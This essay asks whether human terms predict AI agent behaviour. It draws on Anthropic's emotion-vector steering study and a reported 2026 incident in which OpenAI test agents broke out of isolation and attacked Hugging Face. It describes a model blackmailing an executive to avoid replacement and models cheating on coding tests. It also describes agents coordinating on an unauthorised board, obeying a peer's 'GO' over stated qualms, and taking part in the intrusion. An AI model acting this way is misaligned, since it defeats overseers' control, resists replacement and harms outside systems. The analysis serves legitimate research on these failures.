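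Before using a behavioural term, a writer can translate it into the conditions under which the behaviour should occur, a way to measure it, a comparison, and a prediction that would fail if the term were wrong. The prediction matters most. For example, if "peer pressure" is the right term, a model should give in to a wrong answer more often when the answer comes from other people than when it has no named source. That prediction failed when Hu and Qu attributed the answer to numbered people.

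The table shows a possible translation of "learned incapacity".

| Part of the test | Translation |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Fresh conversations in which the user asks for an assessment of a company's policy and supplies its full text |
| Measure | The share of replies that decline, as judged by readers who can't see the company's name |
| Comparison | The same policy under the provider's name and under another company's, on the model before and after reward training |
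| Prediction | Reward training increases refusals more when the policy carries the provider's name |

A model might ordinarily decline because it doesn't have the policy text, so the researchers would supply it. They would start a new conversation each time to prevent earlier refusals from influencing later ones. They would also have to leave out any standing instructions from the provider, which might tell the model not to discuss the company. Outsiders could do all this only if the developer had released both versions of the model.

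Suppose the model declined 5% of requests under either name before reward training, and afterwards declined 40% under the provider's name and 6% under the other. The growth in the gap from zero to 34 percentage points would be good evidence that reward training caused the selective refusal. If the gap had already been 34 points before reward training, the model might still have "learned" to refuse selectively during its earlier training on text, but Lee's explanation by rewards would be wrong.

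The claim of "incapacity" needs a separate test. The researchers could tell the trained model that it may assess its provider, then have readers score that assessment alongside its assessments of other companies. If they were equally good, the model had the capacity all along, and "selective refusal after reward training" would describe the finding more accurately.

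## Do openly human terms predict agents better?

Translating a human term into conditions and measurements takes work, and some writers think it loses something. They argue that words such as "wants", "believes" and "desperate" help us predict what agents will do in situations nobody has measured yet. This is mainly a pattern claim, because treating an agent like a person might predict its behaviour well even if the agent works quite differently from a person. But some of the evidence concerns causes inside the model, which brings the claim closer to a process claim.

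### Why human terms might work

The argument has two premises. The first is that models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger in some way will better predict what each one writes. The second is that developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that developers can't specify how the character should act in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

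In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why such descriptions can work even for simple machines. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers intended, which is how we know, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its situation. We then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

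In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move by the chess program Stockfish better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers", although both are true. He presents the intentional stance as a choice to treat something *as if* it had intentions. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way.

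The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, which is different from assuming that it is like a person. If a slot machine loses players money on average, a rational player who only wants money would stop at once, but a human-like player might chase losses. Anyone who recommends "human terms" for predicting agents therefore has to say which assumption they are making.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest describing a language model as playing a character, and applying words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. If a model plays and we rerun its final reply several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it had never settled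 on one. Shanahan and colleagues think that a conversation similarly leaves many possible characters open and gradually narrows them down.

On this account, a model that pleads not to be shut down is playing a character who fears shutdown, as characters in many stories do. A model playing a part can still do real damage if it has access to tools. However, the account predicts little unless we can say in advance which character a context will produce. If we identify the character only from what the model did, we repeat the mistake that Chomsky found in Skinner's explanation of the remark about the painting.

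### Emotion concepts inside a model

Anthropic's researchers looked for the mechanisms behind one such character in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion word, they extracted a characteristic pattern of numbers, which they call an emotion vector.

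They checked that these vectors tracked more than the wording of the stories. Across a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. In another test, a user told the model that they had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to life-threatening levels, changing nothing else, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied, and the "calm" vector less active.

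The researchers also gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The activation of the vectors strongly predicted which activity the model preferred. Adding a vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read about an activity made it prefer that activity more.

They then strengthened or weakened the vectors by steering, the technique that Lee and colleagues used to change models' bets. In one set of scenarios, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from company emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The released version rarely does so.

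| Change to the model's activity | Effect in the blackmail scenarios |
|---|---|
| Strengthen "desperate" | More blackmail |
| Strengthen "calm" | Less blackmail |
| Weaken "calm" | Extreme replies, including one that presented the choice as blackmail or death |
| Weaken "nervous" | More blackmail |
| Strengthen "anger" moderately | More blackmail |
| Strengthen "anger" a lot | The model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage |

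The second case study used programming tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Strengthening this vector increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it.

This is evidence about internal causes, which a purely behavioural description can't provide. A record of the model's actions could show that it cheats more often after repeated failures, but not whether the failures led to cheating through an internal state like this one or by some other route. Steering changes the state directly while the task stays the same, so a rise in cheating shows that the state can cause it. General disruption of the network is an unlikely explanation, because "desperate" and "calm" had opposite effects.

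The finding also suggests a new prediction. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model noted that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could still process. If that state promotes cheating, a shrinking budget should too, even without failed attempts. We wouldn't expect this from a description limited to failures and cheating.

If we apply McDermott's test and rename the "desperate" vector G0034, the steering results stay the same, but we lose the reason to expect it to become active when time is short, or to expect "calm" to have the opposite effect. The human word helped to make predictions that could have failed. Human terms were less informative about anger, because either more blackmail or a furious public disclosure would have seemed human enough afterwards.

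Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. It says the results don't show whether the model feels anything, and it doesn't claim that the model uses the same mechanisms as a human brain. Unlike a person's mood, the vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write. They may track a character's emotions while the model writes a story, then return to the assistant's.

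*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with research on biological emotion and finds only partial support for the term. Human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, whereas the researchers found a consistent pattern for each emotion in Claude. In people and animals, an emotion also reorganises attention, motivation and decision speed, while the vectors changed Claude's output without comparable effects. Researchers would need evidence of such effects to claim that the same process operates in both.

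The results also fit the extrapolation explanation. According to Anthropic, the model acquired the vectors mainly in its first stage of training, when it learned to predict text. Stories often show desperate people cutting corners, so the "desperate" vector may be part of how the model predicts what such a character would do next. If so, the study has identified part of how the model extrapolates, and the human word is a good guide to behaviour because the model learned the behaviour from human writing.

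### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill with many of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and looked for the test's answers on other companies' computers. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that an outside investigation by two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents took part in the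 attack.

A few days after OpenAI published its findings, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the story in what Patel called "plain English". Patel's essay described three successive "civilizations" of agents (Wright, 2026, *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*). In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects that Patel wrote of the frustration agents "felt" and compared one of them to Alexander the Great. Patel replied that avoiding the language of intention and motivation had no value when the behaviour is hard to understand without it.

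In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio argued against describing agents in openly human terms. Salvaggio points out that the 1,200 agents were mostly one model run many times, so it is unsurprising that they often hit on similar approaches. OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, switched off its safeguards and given it tasks that may have been impossible. Salvaggio calls the agents a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a term for a program that recombines text without understanding it.

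Goedecke replied that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better. Agents persuaded others to sacrifice themselves for the group, formed a hierarchy of planners and workers, and sometimes argued or refused to help. Goedecke thinks that seeing agents as broadly human-like can explain all of these behaviours at once, while seeing them as mere programs requires a new theory for each.

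This explanation fits the event, but it would also fit almost anything else the agents might have done. If every agent had joined in, we could have said that people conform, and if they had all refused, we could have said that people have consciences. To make a risky prediction, we would have had to say beforehand which agents would cooperate and under what conditions. Goedecke links to a 2009 essay, "Bayesians vs. Barbarians", as an early prediction of self-sacrificing agents. The essay is about what rational agents would do to win a war as a society, so it supports Dennett's assumption more than the assumption that agents resemble people.

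Goedecke also notes that sceptics were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. They were wrong about what agents could do, but as Goedecke concedes, a system can be capable without being human-like. Salvaggio's account also came after the event, in August, when it was easy to say that a model trained to find security flaws was bound to find some.

OpenAI's explanation was also retrospective, but it identified conditions that others can test. It listed four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part.

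OpenAI's technical report traces some of these patterns to training. Agents had received rewards after cheating or probing the systems around them, and such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The total rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in that run, but its more serious forms increased sharply. The word "reinforcement" is better justified here than in most descriptions of commercial models, because OpenAI had the training records. Without a yoked copy, though, we can't be sure the increase depended on the rewards.

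The training history also offers another explanation besides the story of civilisations. OpenAI's repairs in early July happened to erase the first message board, and agents built another within days. A human society can recover this way because survivors remember how things worked. But OpenAI had trained the model while the first board existed, so the model's weights may have carried the tendency to build one. OpenAI could test this by training a copy without access to any such board and checking whether its agents still invented one.

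A later experiment is evidence against explaining the intrusion by a fixed desire to break out. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and harness it uses for its public products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is consistent with the role-play account, since different instructions may produce a different character. But a forecaster using that account would still have had to predict that these particular instructions would reduce the attacks.

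Belief and desire are more useful for explaining why many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, even though most already had the correct answer to their task, which they had obtained by cheating. Some had read in a public description of the test that the grader also checked *how* an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra effort gained the agents nothing. From the intentional stance, they kept going because they wanted to pass and falsely believed that the answer wasn't enough.

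On this description, most agents that have the correct answer should stop if we tell them the grader checks only the answer, whereas "extreme persistence" predicts that they will carry on. We can run this test without settling whether a model really has beliefs, because "belief" can mean whatever the agent's context says about the grader.

Researchers could compare the two approaches more widely by asking for forecasts before each new test. One forecaster would reason about the agents as people, and another only from past rates. A standard way to score a forecast is

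(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose the first forecaster gives an 80% probability that most agents will stop, and the second gives 30%. If most do stop, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49. One result would say little, but an average over many tests would show whether human terms predict better and for which kinds of behaviour. Their record in existing experiments is mixed. Models follow a repeated wrong answer even when it comes from nobody in particular, which someone thinking of peer pressure would not have expected.

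### What human terms cost

Even a term that predicts well may mislead people in other ways. Anthropic accepts that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust or excessive attachment, and its own experiments show how trust could be misplaced. When the researchers weakened the "calm" vector, the model cheated more and its text filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened the "desperate" vector, cheating rose just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical. A supervisor who relied on tone to tell whether the model was under pressure, as people often do with colleagues, would have missed those cases.

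An agent's apparent scruples can also be misleading. During the intrusion, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Even in its sober account, OpenAI uses human terms, writing that the agent "forgot its initial qualms". "Forgot" suggests a lapse of memory, but the agent next remarked that authorisation had arrived. It may have inferred that it now had permission, as agents seem to do after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A reminder might help an agent that forgot, but not one that accepts permission from anybody. Such statements still have some value as evidence, since other agents objected and did refuse to take part.

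Critics also worry that human terms shift blame from companies to their products. Olson argues that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from OpenAI's failure to use proper safeguards or act on early warnings. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thinks the "rogue" framing lets a company blame the model instead of its own experiment. Ahmed (2026) warns in Fortune that attaching human qualities to AI can hide who is accountable.

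OpenAI had a lot to account for. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The company had systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Goedecke answers that a human-like description doesn't excuse anyone. If OpenAI's interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could hold the company responsible without denying that the interns had minds. This is logically right, but the critics are concerned with how readers react, which none of them measured. An experimenter could give some readers an account that says the agents "went rogue" and others one that says OpenAI ran a test without its usual monitoring, then ask both groups who was to blame. Both accounts would have to contain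 the same facts, because leaving out the late-May warning could shift blame regardless of the wording.

The third drawback is that readers may draw unsupported conclusions about whether AI agents have feelings or moral status. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that some critics fear human terms will prepare the public to grant AI systems a moral standing they haven't earned. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

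The word "death", for example, implies too much. When an agent's run ends, the model's weights are unchanged, and a developer who has kept the record can start another copy from the same point. CBS News reports that some agents used similar language themselves, pressing others to accept "permadeath" for the sake of the "collective", even at the expense of their own tasks. Whether or not ending a run counts as death, a developer needs to know that an agent may abandon its assigned task when other agents urge it to.

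Olson makes the opposite claim about experience, that AI systems have no wants or needs and are not sentient. Goedecke replies that nobody knows whether conscious machines are possible. The agents' own messages can't show whether the agents have experiences.

Henry Shevlin, who advised caution with rich psychological terms in 2019 and now works at Google DeepMind, says that refusing all human terms can also mislead people. Hurley quotes him warning about "insufficient" anthropomorphism, because people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at the same company, wants researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". A researcher can accept both positions by expecting agents to cooperate, bargain and persuade without describing any of them as suicidal.

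One decision during the incident illustrates Shevlin's concern. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using a shared system as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't report how the staff thought about the agents, so we can't say that thinking of them as tools caused the mistake. Someone who imagined a group of determined people with a secret noticeboard might well have worried more, but so might someone who knew only that agents use the notes they find and that some of those notes explained how to get past the controls.
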